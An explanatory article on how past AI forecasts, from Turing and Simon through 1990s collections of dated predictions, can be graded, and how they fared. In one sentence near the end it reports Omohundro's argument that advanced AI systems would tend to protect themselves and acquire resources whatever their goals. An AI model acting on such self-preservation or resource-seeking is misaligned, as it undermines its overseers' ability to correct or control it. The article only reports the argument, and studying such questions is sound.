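# How earlier predictions of AI held up, and what 1990s forecasts missed

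## How an old forecast is scored

Since 1950, researchers, futurists, government panels and, more recently, participants in forecasting tournaments have predicted what artificial intelligence (AI) would be able to do, by which year, and how it would affect work and society. Many of those years have now passed, so anyone can compare the predictions with what happened. The verdict depends a good deal on the method of grading. A grader who counts the predictions that came true may call a set of forecasts a success, while one who looks for what the set left out may call it a failure. For example, some graders rate the forecasts of the 1990s highly, but critics say they overlooked the methods behind nearly all of today's AI.

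Much of the record is about human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can. Forecasters have defined it differently, and whether a date looks early or late can depend on the definition. Other forecasts are about something narrower, such as a program that beats the world chess champion. The forecast horizon is the time between when a forecast is made and the date it refers to.

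### The field since 1956

The field of AI took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Most of the early work was symbolic AI, which means programs that reason with rules and symbols written by people. Results fell short of what the field's leaders had promised, and governments cut their support in the 1970s. Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, which are symbolic programs containing the rules a specialist uses in one narrow field. It fell again around the end of the decade. Researchers use the term "AI winter" for a period when funding and interest fall after disappointed expectations.

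In the 1990s many researchers retreated to narrower problems, and some avoided the name AI. Work continued in machine learning, in which programs derive their behaviour from data instead of from hand-written rules. One kind of machine-learning model is the neural network, which is made of many simple connected units. Training on data adjusts the strengths of the connections. In 2012 a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field turned to such networks. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, followed later in the decade and reached the general public in 2022.

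As of late 2026, the strongest AI systems write software, produce new mathematical results and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Researchers disagree about whether that amounts to human-level AI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the task horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person.

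### Three ways of being wrong

Suppose someone had predicted in 1970 that a machine would beat the world chess champion by 1980. A machine did so in 1997. The forecaster would have been right about the event but wrong about the date by seventeen years, which is a different mistake from predicting something that never happens.

Careful graders check separately whether an event happened and whether it happened on time. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked forecasts from 16 documents, including government reports and United Nations projections, all with horizons of ten years or more. Mullins recorded whether each event had happened, and then whether it had happened on time, meaning within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. An event predicted in 1990 for 2000 would have to happen between 1997 and 2003. The allowance grows with the horizon,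 so an event predicted in 1964 for 2000 would count as on time if it happened between about 1989 and about 2011.

Mullins also recorded the error in years, once with a sign for early or late and once without. Both are necessary. If one event comes ten years before its predicted date and another ten years after, the signed errors average zero, which a reader might mistake for accuracy.

Being good at predicting whether something will happen doesn't necessarily mean being good at predicting when. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that expert opinion produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting the timing.

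The remaining kind of error is the omission, or false negative, which is an important development that a set of forecasts did not name. Checking the statements on a list cannot reveal omissions. If 15 of the 20 statements on a list came true, its hit rate, the share of its statements that came true, is 75%. But if the list includes only four of the ten technologies that came to matter most in the period, it missed 60% of them. Adding another 20 safe statements that all came true would raise the hit rate to 87.5%, but the list would still include only four of the ten technologies.

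Weather forecasters have long kept both counts. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research illustrates them with an invented year of daily rain forecasts. The forecasters predicted rain on 120 days, and it rained on 82 of those. It also rained on 23 days when they had not predicted it. So 68% of the rain forecasts came true (82 of 120), and the forecasters had predicted 78% of the rainy days (82 of 105). Meteorologists call the 68% figure the "success ratio" and the 78% figure the "hit rate", terms that are easy to confuse.

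To count what a technology forecast missed, someone must first list the developments that mattered, which is only possible afterwards. Weather forecasts are easier to score because a year has 365 days and everyone agrees which were wet. The number of omissions in a technology forecast depends on how finely the list is divided, since machine learning could be one item or twenty separate applications. It also depends on what counts as predicting a development. A forecaster who expected computers to understand speech, but assumed that people would write the rules for it, foresaw the capability and missed the method. Anyone who says that 1990s forecasters overlooked machine learning needs to specify whether they missed the capability or the method.

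Most assessments of old forecasts do not count omissions. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, had experts grade 81 statements from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. The average grade was 0.76 on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The score rises to 0.81 if a grade of half true or better counts as correct, and to 0.89 if a statement only had to point to a line of research that had advanced and was still active. The score therefore depends on the scoring rule even when nobody disputes the facts, and none of the three scores would change if the forecasters had missed every other new weapon of the period. Kott and Perconti call the absence of false negatives a "far more profound limitation" than the difficulties their graders had, and they consider failing to forecast a technology just as serious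 as falsely predicting one.

### Forecasts that come with a probability

Some forecasters state a probability instead of a flat yes or no, which lets a grader take their confidence into account. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. With *p* for the probability of each event, *x* for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and *n* forecasts in all:

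B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who gave 0.9 to an event that happened, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that did not, has squared gaps of 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, which average about 0.137. That is better than the 0.25 a person gets by always saying 0.5. The 0.6 forecast accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the total penalty, and without it the score would have been 0.025.

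The score comes from the U.S. Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the gaps for rain and for no rain separately, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the figures above. Brier scores from two publications are directly comparable only if both use the same version. He squared the gaps so that forecasters could not improve their expected score by announcing something other than what they believed. On the 0-to-1 version, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse one of 0.30 by claiming certainty.

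It is easy to beat a forecaster who always says 0.5, though. Brier printed ten real forecasts from a stretch in which it rained three times, and they scored 0.19 on his scale. A forecaster who knew in advance only that it would rain three times in ten could have said 0.3 every time and scored 0.42, against 0.50 for always saying 0.5. The advantage of knowing the base rate grows as events get rarer. If five out of a hundred proposed breakthroughs arrive, a person who gives each one a 5% chance scores 0.0475 on the 0-to-1 version, which looks excellent but shows no ability to pick the five.

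Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts, and rain fell in only half of the cases where the forecasters had given it a probability of 80% or more. They were overconfident, although it did rain more often when they gave higher probabilities. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that good calibration alone proves little, because anyone can achieve it by predicting a 50% chance of heads before each toss of a fair coin.

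Old statements about AI seldom allow either calculation. In a review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser found that forecasters in past long-range exercises mostly gave no degree of confidence, or wrote "possibly" or "likely". A grader can then only work out the hit rate, which is hard to interpret. Being right half the time is a poor result for someone who was 90% sure but a fair one for someone who was 50% sure. A hit rate also doesn't account for difficulty, so a forecaster can raise it with easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above a figure it passed long ago.

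### Where the grading goes wrong

Vague wording causes the most trouble in scoring, because the grader has to decide what the forecaster claimed. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1964 prediction that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". This came true in 1997 if a machine that plays chess better than any person qualifies, but it failed if the machine has to be intelligent in general. Another forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Forecasts of human-level AI are especially prone to this problem. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) note that general machine intelligence has been the most common target of AI forecasts and that nobody has a metric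 for progress towards it.

Graders have several ways of handling vague or hedged forecasts, and each changes the result. Kott and Perconti threw out statements too vague to assess. They also removed caveats, so "it is possible, if research goes well" became a plain assertion that the technology would exist. This penalizes a cautious forecaster whose technology failed to appear, and gives full credit to one who hedged everything and got lucky. Mullins kept a standard dictionary for loose phrases and recorded how much interpretation each verdict needed. Of the forecasts she verified, 22% needed none and 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot. She could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts that had passed her test for clarity, so it is unknown how the other 43% would have scored.

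Graders also know what happened after the forecast was made. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) showed in three experiments that people who have heard an outcome come to see it as having been more or less inevitable. This can make a grader of old forecasts too generous or too harsh. A grader who knows about smartphones may read one into a vague sentence about portable communication and mark it correct. The same grader may find it incredible that anyone in 1995 failed to foresee the rise of neural networks, even though the evidence at the time pointed several ways. Using more graders does not help much, since they all know the same history. It helps more to use documents from the time to decide what each statement meant and which developments the forecast should have included.

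Muehlhauser observes that people who think long-range forecasting works quote a few prescient examples, while people who think it hopeless quote a few bad failures. Both groups can find their examples in the same archive. If 900 out of 1,000 forecasts were wrong, someone could still fill a book with the 100 that were right. Judging how accurate forecasts were overall therefore requires counting the forgotten ones as well as the famous ones.

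Counting correct forecasts can mislead even when the sample is complete, because forecasts often succeed or fail together. Kott and Perconti merged statements that were nearly the same, but their list still has separate entries for a drone carrying a laser designator, swarms of armed drones, and missiles cued by a drone's sensors. All three depend on capable unmanned aircraft, so counting them as independent successes credits one good guess three times. Similarly, a forecaster in 1985 who expected expert systems to spread through medicine, law and engineering would have been marked wrong three times for a single bad guess.

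People's answers are correlated too. In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a version of the method to choose research priorities. Fifteen experts answered open questions and received a summary of everyone's replies to comment on, and 12 of them then rated the proposals. Because these experts had read the same summary, their ratings carry less information than 12 independent ratings would.

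Finally, many forecasts have not yet reached their target dates. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-running study of expert political judgement included questions with horizons of up to 25 years, but Muehlhauser reports that when Tetlock published his results in 2005, only a few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their dates. Grading early also biases the results. A forecast that something will exist by 2040 can come true at any time before then but cannot fail until 2040, so an early count can include successes but no failures. The reverse is true of forecasts that something will not exist. In 2018, Kott and Perconti's experts graded forecasts of both kinds for 2020. If they found no robotic scout vehicle, the forecast that there would be one still had two years to come true. If they found no laser weapons on ground vehicles or aircraft, the forecast that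 there would be none could still turn out to be wrong.

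## Famous predictions from 1950 to 1990, read in their sources

Accounts of AI's overconfident past tend to rely on a few quotations from the 1950s and 1960s. Writers copy them from one another, and some of the quotations have lost a condition or their second half. In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the originals and often found that later accounts did not match them. He puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but thinks people commonly exaggerate how extreme some of the famous predictions were.

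### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He thought this would take about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (125 megabytes), some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of his day.

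Many retellings overstate this claim. The machine only has to fool people three times in ten during a short chat, and Turing did not say it would be able to do a person's work. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who introduced Turing's paper for a 2004 edition, points out that Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition. A machine could think and still lose because it answered unlike a person.

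The prediction came true about 25 years late. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online test in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4, with the best of their prompts, passed in 49.7% of games. GPT-3.5 passed in 20%, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled test in which interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and actual humans for human 67% of the time. Those interrogators talked to one partner at a time, but Turing's 70% figure was for a game with three players. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used three players and five-minute games. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, so they were right only 27% of the time. Under Mullins's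 rule, which allows an error of 30% of the forecast horizon, Turing's prediction would have counted as on time until 2015.

Critics object that five minutes is too short. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out that the interrogator must split the time between two conversations, which gives the chatbot fewer chances to make a mistake. In a replication with 15-minute games, some models still passed, though by a narrower margin, while another team's three-player experiment had a contrasting result. The time limit matters a good deal for inferring intelligence from the test, but less for judging Turing's prediction, because he specified five minutes.

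Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He gave no way to check this, but Copeland wrote in 2004 that debate over the test "still rages". Turing's suggestion about method has held up better. In the same paper, he proposed building a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He had already tried to teach a simple machine of this kind, with limited success.

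### Simon and Newell's ten-year list

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America, prepared with his colleague Allen Newell and published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The two had helped write one of the first programs that could prove mathematical theorems. The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show how little other evidence they had. Simon mentioned a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, and another that played a fair game of checkers. He warned that successful examples were "still very few", then made four predictions for the next ten years.

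The first prediction was that a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997), a mailing-list post reviewing the predictions a few months after the match, counts this as "arguably" a success, because the official title was not at stake.

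The second was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Sullivan's best candidate was the Robbins problem, a question in algebra from the 1930s that software at Argonne National Laboratory solved in 1996. However, a person had posed the problem, so the software supplied the proof without discovering the theorem. AI systems now produce new mathematical results, so only the date the prediction came true is in dispute, and every candidate date is decades after 1967. An article in Fortune (1958) predicted almost the same thing but said only that it might happen "someday", which was a much safer prediction but much less useful to anyone making plans.

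Simon and Newell's third prediction was that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. This prediction is hard to grade without knowing which critics they meant. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and someone whose judgement Simon trusted had told him the results were aesthetically interesting. Forty years later, Sullivan had no example to offer and asked other readers of the list for one.

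The fourth prediction shows why the original wording matters. As Sullivan quotes it, psychologists would come to express most of their theories as programs or as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Conversable Economist's version stops after "qualitative statements", which makes the prediction almost impossible to get wrong, since a great many psychological theories are qualitative statements. The full version is a bold claim about psychology as a whole. Sullivan thought it difficult to assess, though he noted that computer models of thought had become influential.

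Simon also said that the range of problems machines could handle would grow until it matched the range the human mind could handle. This part of his prediction comes closest to describing human-level AI, and the only date he gave for it was "a visible future". After these first programs, Newell turned increasingly to the limitations and inflexibilities that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024).

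In his most quoted sentence, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to describe the jobs that people would keep. Simon was applying the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, under which each task goes to whoever is relatively better at it. He expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and some jobs in problem-solving and face-to-face service.

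The context helps Simon less than Muehlhauser suggests. People can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything, because machines are best used where their lead is greatest. Simon also separated his technological claim from his economic one, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". His claim about what machines would be able to do by 1980 was therefore as sweeping as it sounds, and it was wrong. The context only shows that his forecast about employment was much more modest.

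### Good's moving dates and Minsky's generation

The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving ranges and rough odds. He expected that once a machine was good enough, people would set it to design a better one, and that progress in science would then become explosive. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had needed billions of years to produce a human baby and had spent only about a million of them on the human form, so he reasoned that getting from the lizard to the baby, and from there to "baby Newton", would cost comparatively little. Muehlhauser collected four of his estimates:

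| Year of statement | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", if anyone built one within a century | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (about 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | A machine able to improve on its own design, and the resulting explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | More likely than not before 2001 |
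| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good pushed back his predicted date for an ultraintelligent machine by 16 years, or two years for every year that passed. He deserves credit for revising the date, and for stating his uncertainty when few others did. But his ranges were far too narrow. The last one ended in 2004, and nobody had built such a machine by then.

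Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. Because he said "may", the prediction is nearly impossible to prove wrong. He was much firmer in 1967, writing that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened between 1992 and 1997, and it didn't.

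People often attribute an even bolder prediction to Minsky. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach reported Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the "general intelligence of an average human being", and that it would reach genius level within months after that. Other researchers supposedly told Darrach that 15 years was more realistic.

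Minsky denied having said it, and according to the historian Pamela McCorduck he wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". He said he had agreed at the time with John McCarthy, another Dartmouth organiser, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that the laboratory was changing computers and had shown Darrach nothing, and that Darrach described demonstrations anyway. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that the robot, which could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth.

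None of this proves that Minsky was misquoted. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, and his earliest source for Minsky endorsing McCarthy's range is from 1981, when Minsky had good reason to present his earlier views as cautious. But only three years before the article, Minsky had given a timescale of a generation in print, so three to eight years would have been a drastic change. The 1967 statement is safer to grade because Minsky published it himself, and it also turned out to be wrong.

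### The doubters

Most early publications on AI give no date for anything like human-level AI, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The famous quotations may therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study's estimate that machines would do little significant military thinking on their own before 1980. He hoped for about 15 years of close cooperation between people and computers before then, and added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought human-level machines were more than 50 years away.

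Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, said at a panel discussion in 1961 that computers were good at long calculations but clumsy at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. He suspected that such tasks needed a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job and groups of components performed each function together. His description fits a neural network fairly well, and he warned that people might find designing such a computer very difficult.

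In 1963 Shannon described three lines of research. The logical approach looked for procedures that would solve every problem of a given class. Heuristic programming, the approach of Simon and Newell, used rules of thumb where no such procedure was available, and Shannon expected "remarkable advances" from it in the next ten or twenty years. The third approach simulated the brain's nerve cells. He thought it had "a long-range future" but expected nothing spectacular for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Simulated networks had a few thousand cells at most. He put the brain's total at ten billion (it is closer to 86 billion), and nobody knew how to connect that many. An image-recognition contest in 2012, 49 years later, turned much of the field to neural networks. Shannon was right about the method and about the long wait, and few forecasts from the period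 hold up as well.

Optimistic experts did not always persuade outsiders either. At the 1961 panel, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, said he was no expert on computers, then argued that their abilities were limited. McCarthy told him that his picture was "almost completely false". Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory could still possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. (A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than a 704.) He also offered to bet that the machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

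The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". He saw a pattern in which early successes led to grand claims, and unexpected difficulties then led to disappointment. He argued that people use context to resolve the many ambiguities in human language, and that they recognise objects through unconscious processes quite unlike a program's step-by-step operations. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call these points "astoundingly prescient" for 1965. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

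Dreyfus correctly judged that one approach to AI would stall, but he wrongly treated its limits as limits of digital computers. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines. In the long run, he thought, researchers would have to consider machines that were not digital. Digital computers have since mastered chess, and they now translate languages and hold conversations. Muehlhauser partly defends him by arguing that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. On that reading, most of the report is right. But as Armstrong and colleagues point out, Dreyfus didn't foresee that AI researchers would find other methods for the same computers.

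Some negative assessments directly affected funding. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government then cancelled its support for translation research. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had certain limits, and afterward money for research on neural networks of any kind nearly disappeared. A 1973 report by James Lighthill became the basis for the British government's decision to end support for AI research at all but two universities. These assessments are hard to score as forecasts, because cutting a field's funding helps cause the lack of progress that the critics expected.

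Historians disagree about whether all of AI declined at this point. Nils Nilsson, himself an early AI researcher, describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", and the computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was growing explosively in 1974. The histories Muehlhauser read do agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be and had become wary of predicting it.

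### Expert systems and the first talk of an AI winter

Expectations rose again in the early 1980s, this time because companies were using AI products. The first commercially successful expert system, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' computer orders and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. AI industry sales grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

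In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. Ten years later, no one had built a computer that was intelligent in anything like the sense Good or Minsky had meant.

It is less clear whether anyone had promised human-level AI. Muehlhauser finds the evidence mixed but concludes that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about narrow systems that companies could sell, rather than human-level AI. One *Fortune* article from 1982 opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it dealt with how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Another from 1984 criticized expert systems for being unable to learn, and reported that Minsky and his fellow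 researcher Roger Schank thought the new systems relied largely on 20-year-old techniques that had become affordable. Muehlhauser also cites a collection of published forecasts, which contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. All three, including two by the roboticist Hans Moravec, extrapolated from computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The small number is weaker evidence than it seems, because Muehlhauser suspects that the people who assembled the collection searched mostly within their own circles.

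The phrase "AI winter" dates from a 1984 panel discussion among senior researchers, at the height of this boom. The moderator, Drew McDermott, described a "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. They worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster, and he urged them to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public. The warning was a good forecast, as funding fell around the end of the decade. Some of the researchers who gave it remembered the 1960s.

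If the 1980s boom was about narrow products, its collapse is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI. Few researchers at the time predicted thinking machines, though some critics count the collapse as the second failure of that prediction.

### Five case studies

In hindsight, Shannon was a better guide than Minsky, but it is harder to say whether anyone could have known that at the time. Armstrong and colleagues took up this question in case studies of five famous predictions. They first classified each one as a date, a scenario, a plan or a statement about problems in the field, and identified what it relied on, such as a model, a trend or an expert's judgement. They then extracted a falsifiable claim, looked for unstated assumptions, and asked how credible the prediction would have seemed without knowledge of what came later.

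Armstrong and colleagues' first case is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. The proposal called for ten people to spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and predicted "a significant advance" on at least one of them. Armstrong and colleagues found it careful and well organised. Its writers had built working machines and had a record of reducing difficult problems to simple models, and nobody yet knew that understanding English would be so much harder than advanced calculation. A critic could have pointed out that a leading computer of the day had only 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone expecting it to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Even so, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that in 1955 the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available.

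Dreyfus's predictions held up better than the Dartmouth group's, though a sensible reader in 1965 had reason to discount him because he was an outsider with no training in the field and contradicted nearly everyone in it. Armstrong and colleagues think the researchers of 1965 should have been less certain and should have watched to see whether the cycle of excitement and disappointment he described continued. They don't conclude that people should trust outsiders, who are usually wrong. Muehlhauser guessed that if he had read for less than 15 hours at the time and talked mostly to optimists, he might well have believed Simon and Minsky, while more than 40 hours of reading would probably have brought him closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't know how Dreyfus's work would have seemed to someone unaware of the next 50 years.

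Hindsight is a bigger problem in the third case, the philosopher John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" argument. Searle imagined following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not understand, and argued that a computer running a program would understand no more than he did. He set no limit on what such a machine could do, so his argument contains no prediction. Armstrong and colleagues drew predictions from the intuitions behind it, including that symbolic AI would fail because its programmers mistook labels such as "red" and "block" for understanding. They count that prediction as correct, but they formulated it in 2014, long after symbolic AI had declined. A reader in 1980 might have drawn a quite different prediction from the same paper.

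The two remaining cases are later. Nine volunteers graded 172 statements about 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues thought that impressive for such specific claims, but Kurzweil had credited himself with 102 out of 108 in his own reviews. In the last case, a 2008 paper, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals. Armstrong and colleagues judged his argument sound as a warning of what could happen but weaker as a claim about what must happen.

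Armstrong and colleagues conclude that experts on AI are generally overconfident and that explicit models deserve more trust than personal judgement. They draw on earlier research which found that experts do well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and people predicting human-level AI get almost no feedback. They also distinguish work that needs only effort and resources, which managers can schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new idea, which nobody can schedule. Simon and Newell treated the rest of AI as if it needed only effort and resources. The explanation fits the history, but the five cases were chosen because they were famous, so they cannot show how often experts are wrong.

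## Collections of dated predictions of human-level AI

The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, paid researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, the oldest from 1950, a broader sample than the famous predictions. Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave some sort of date for human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

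They reported that people tend to predict that human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions are no different from anyone else's. The first finding is weaker than it sounds, and the second comes from misreading a spreadsheet.

### Turning statements into dates

Very few of the 95 statements gave a year and a 50% chance, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single date. He used the midpoint of a range, so I. J. Good's 1970 estimate of 1994, give or take ten years, became 1994. For a group of experts, he used the median answer. If someone had predicted only a machine slightly below human level, or only a superintelligent one, he left the date unchanged because the list had about as many of one kind as the other.

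The rules make the statements comparable, but they discard uncertainty and are sensitive to wording. AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive, notes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing. Armstrong's midpoint rule could put them 50 years apart. He knew others might read the statements differently, and in *AI timeline prediction data* he invited readers to work out their own dates from a copy that omitted his.

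AI Impacts recorded two dates for each prediction instead of one. The first is the earliest year by which the prediction implies that human-level AI will more likely than not exist, and the second is the latest year by which it implies that human-level AI will more likely than not still not exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both dates, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second, 2080.

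AI Impacts also cleaned the list. It removed survey results, duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that weren't about general AI, and some data that seemed to have been collected in a biased way. It added a few missing predictions and ended up with 65, nearly a third fewer than before. The medians hardly changed. Armstrong's dates still had a median of 2030, and AI Impacts' own two sets of dates had medians of 2037 and 2033.

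### Always twenty years away?

Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 predictions (39%). In Armstrong's earlier blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, twelve predictions put it more than 75 years ahead, and half of the rest put it 15 to 30 years ahead.

The predictions cluster around 20 years, but they did not always put AI that far away, since nearly two-thirds (61 of 95) fell outside the 16-to-25-year range. The usual explanation for the cluster is that 20 years is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important and far enough away that nobody can prove the prediction wrong during the predictor's career. Armstrong's method may also have added to the cluster, since it could turn a statement such as "within forty years" into a prediction of 20. Some people may also have had reasons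 to expect AI in about 20 years. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts called the evidence for a 20-year tendency weak and saw little evidence that a bias was behind it.

Asking the same person twice, years apart, can reveal a habit of always predicting human-level AI in 20 years. Someone who really expects it in 2030 should say in 1990 that it is 40 years away and in 2010 that it is 20 years away, while someone with the habit will say 20 years both times. But the collection mostly compares different people at different times, so we can't use it to tell this habit from a change in who was making the predictions.

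### Predictions and life expectancy

Another popular claim is that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, partly after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes took public predictions of when humans would upload their minds into computers and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn 70. The two reportedly matched in every case. Kelly heard the story second-hand, and nobody kept the data.

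Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions of human-level AI. In 12 of these (22%), the predicted date fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Armstrong's earlier post gave 6 out of 37 (16%). Whether those shares are high or low is hard to say without knowing how many predictions would fall in that range by chance.

AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's age and how many years away they predicted AI to be. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a 30-year-old would predict AI in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in about 10.

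The law could still hold for mind uploading. Uploading might save the predictor from death more directly than human-level AI would, so wishful thinking is more likely to affect predictions about it. A much weaker claim, that many people expect AI before they die, may well be true, but wishful thinking isn't needed to explain it, since any 30-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years fits that description.

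### The mistake about experts

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to predictions of when AI would arrive, because their graphs of expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical. Four years later, Katja Grace (2016) of AI Impacts explained in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the graphs had not compared experts with non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

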